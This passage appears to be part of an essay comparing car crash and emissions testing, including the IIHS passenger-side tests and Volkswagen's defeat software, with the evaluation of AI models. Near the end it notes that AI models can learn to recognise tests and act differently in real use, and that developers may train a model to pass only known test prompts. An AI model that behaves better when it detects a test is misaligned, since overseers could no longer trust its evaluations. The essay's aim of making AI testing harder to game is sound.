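IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first, since every car has a driver. When it repeated its older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that makers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the 40% test on the opposite side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no such reason to protect both sides. This is some of the best evidence from the car industry for having several testers who choose their own tests.

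Makers reacted quickly to the 2016 results. In 2017 IIHS tested 13 midsize cars on the passenger's side. Ten earned a good rating, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*. The 2016 tests covered a different kind of vehicle, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. But by 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

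### Do better ratings save lives?

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver-side ratings with the number of driver deaths per driver in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

| Rating | Risk of death compared with a poor-rated vehicle |
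|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

The almost equal figures for good and acceptable suggest that the difference between those two grades mattered little for drivers' survival. The effect on small overlap crashes alone is probably larger than the effect on all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that the study counted every frontal crash from 2012 to 2020 because federal records do not identify small overlap crashes. When the test began, these made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings on the older test. If the whole benefit came from a quarter of the deaths, a 12% reduction overall would mean 48% fewer deaths in that quarter.

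Both researchers work for IIHS, which was evaluating its own test. Safer drivers may also choose safer cars, and adjusting for drivers' age and sex only partly corrects for this.

A newer estimate covers all of the institute's original crash tests. For each year, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, worked out how many more people would have died if the share of cars with a good rating had never risen:

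lives saved = deaths × e × (g − g₀) / (1 − e × g)

Here e is the reduction in the death rate in good-rated cars compared with all others, g is the share of rated cars with a good rating that year, and g₀ is the share at the start. With 1,000 deaths, an e of 20% and a rise in g from 10% to 60%, the formula gives about 114 lives saved. The total for 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved, of which the passenger-side test accounted for 185. That test began in 2017, and the passenger seat is often empty. The total may include lives that federal standards or other ratings saved, although Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this by comparing cars with the same airbags and stability control.

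Other studies are less favourable. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles overall, but not in every group, and the differences were not always statistically significant. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between IIHS side ratings and the deaths of adults in back seats; 58% of those in good-rated cars died, compared with 55% in poor-rated ones. However, only 172 of the passengers were in rated cars, and the data covered only crashes in which someone died, so they left out any crash in which a good design kept everyone alive.

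The choice of crash dummy may also affect who is protected. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found that women in their 20s to 40s were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in comparable crashes. They suggest that one reason may be the industry's reliance on dummies the size of an average man. In 2022 IIHS added a back-seat dummy representing a small woman to one of its tests.

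### Volkswagen and the fixed laboratory test

Unlike the crash standards, American emissions rules require the government to approve a car before it goes on sale. Volkswagen got this approval for cars that broke the rules. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds called a drive cycle. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised these sequences and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road the software cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In 2014 the engineers improved the software's detection of tests by making it check the angle of the steering wheel too. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this kind of software.

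The discovery came from a small study with a different aim. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars sold in the United States, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. The researchers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results:

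| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Within the limit, except on a hilly route, where it was about 10 times the limit |

The road tests showed a problem but not its cause. The BMW also went far over the limit on hills, so a high reading alone did not prove cheating. The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated the tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For about 18 months, its employees blamed innocent technical faults. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015. The EPA publicly accused the company on September 18 and announced a week later that it would add screening for cheating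 software to its checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Engineers had to program Volkswagen's software to recognise a test, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Carder and colleagues proposed making car tests harder to recognise by using surprise drive cycles, or cycles that regulators change from time to time.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

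A car model stays much the same for years, and IIHS carries a rating over to the next model year if nothing important has changed. AI models change much faster, which makes testing a random sample each year less effective. Suppose a regulator tests a random fifth of all models each year. A faulty car that stays on sale for five years has a 67% chance of being tested, but a faulty AI model that its developer replaces after four months has only about a 7% chance. Since there are few frontier models, a regulator would do better to test them all.

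Buying the product to test it also works less well for AI than for cars. An outside tester can buy access to a public AI model and check that it matches the version that earned the published score, but cannot buy a model before its release or the version without refusals, which is never sold. Late results are also more harmful for AI because a developer, unlike a carmaker with a faulty car, cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

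Crash testers can also check whether their tests predict injuries. NHTSA keeps a record of every fatal crash on American public roads, so researchers can compare ratings with deaths. AI has no comparable record, and the worst outcomes that developers test for have not happened. No one can say how much less harm, if any, a model causes when it scores ten points better on a safety test. Road measurements are also harder to replicate for AI, because anyone can drive a car on a public road with instruments attached, but most of the evidence about how people use a closed model is on its developer's servers.

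Car crash tests and AI tests differ most in what happens when a maker prepares for them. Euro NCAP can publish its procedures because a maker that strengthens a car to pass has still made a stronger car, at least on the side the test covers. A developer that trains a model on the test questions may improve only the model's score, so AI testers can publish their methods but not all of their questions.

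### What AI testers can still copy

Euro NCAP's rules for selecting test cars would work for AI with few changes. A tester could take the model from the same service that customers use, state exactly which version it tested, and penalise a developer that submitted a version made specially for testing. The developer could still pay for the test, as long as it could not choose the version or the questions, or block publication of the result.

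AI testers can also vary a known test, as IIHS did when it crashed cars on the passenger's side. A developer that knows a test covers requests in English for help with cyberattacks may train its model to refuse only those requests. A tester could make the same requests in Telugu, or spread them over several conversations, without announcing the change. IIHS needed only seven extra crashes to find four cars with a weak side, and changing a prompt sent through an API costs far less than crashing an SUV.

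Someone also needs the power to act on what the testers find. The West Virginia researchers published their measurements, but they could not make Volkswagen explain them or fix its cars. Regulators with legal authority had to do that. UK AISI could measure a similar gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, but it has no legal power to make the developer explain it.
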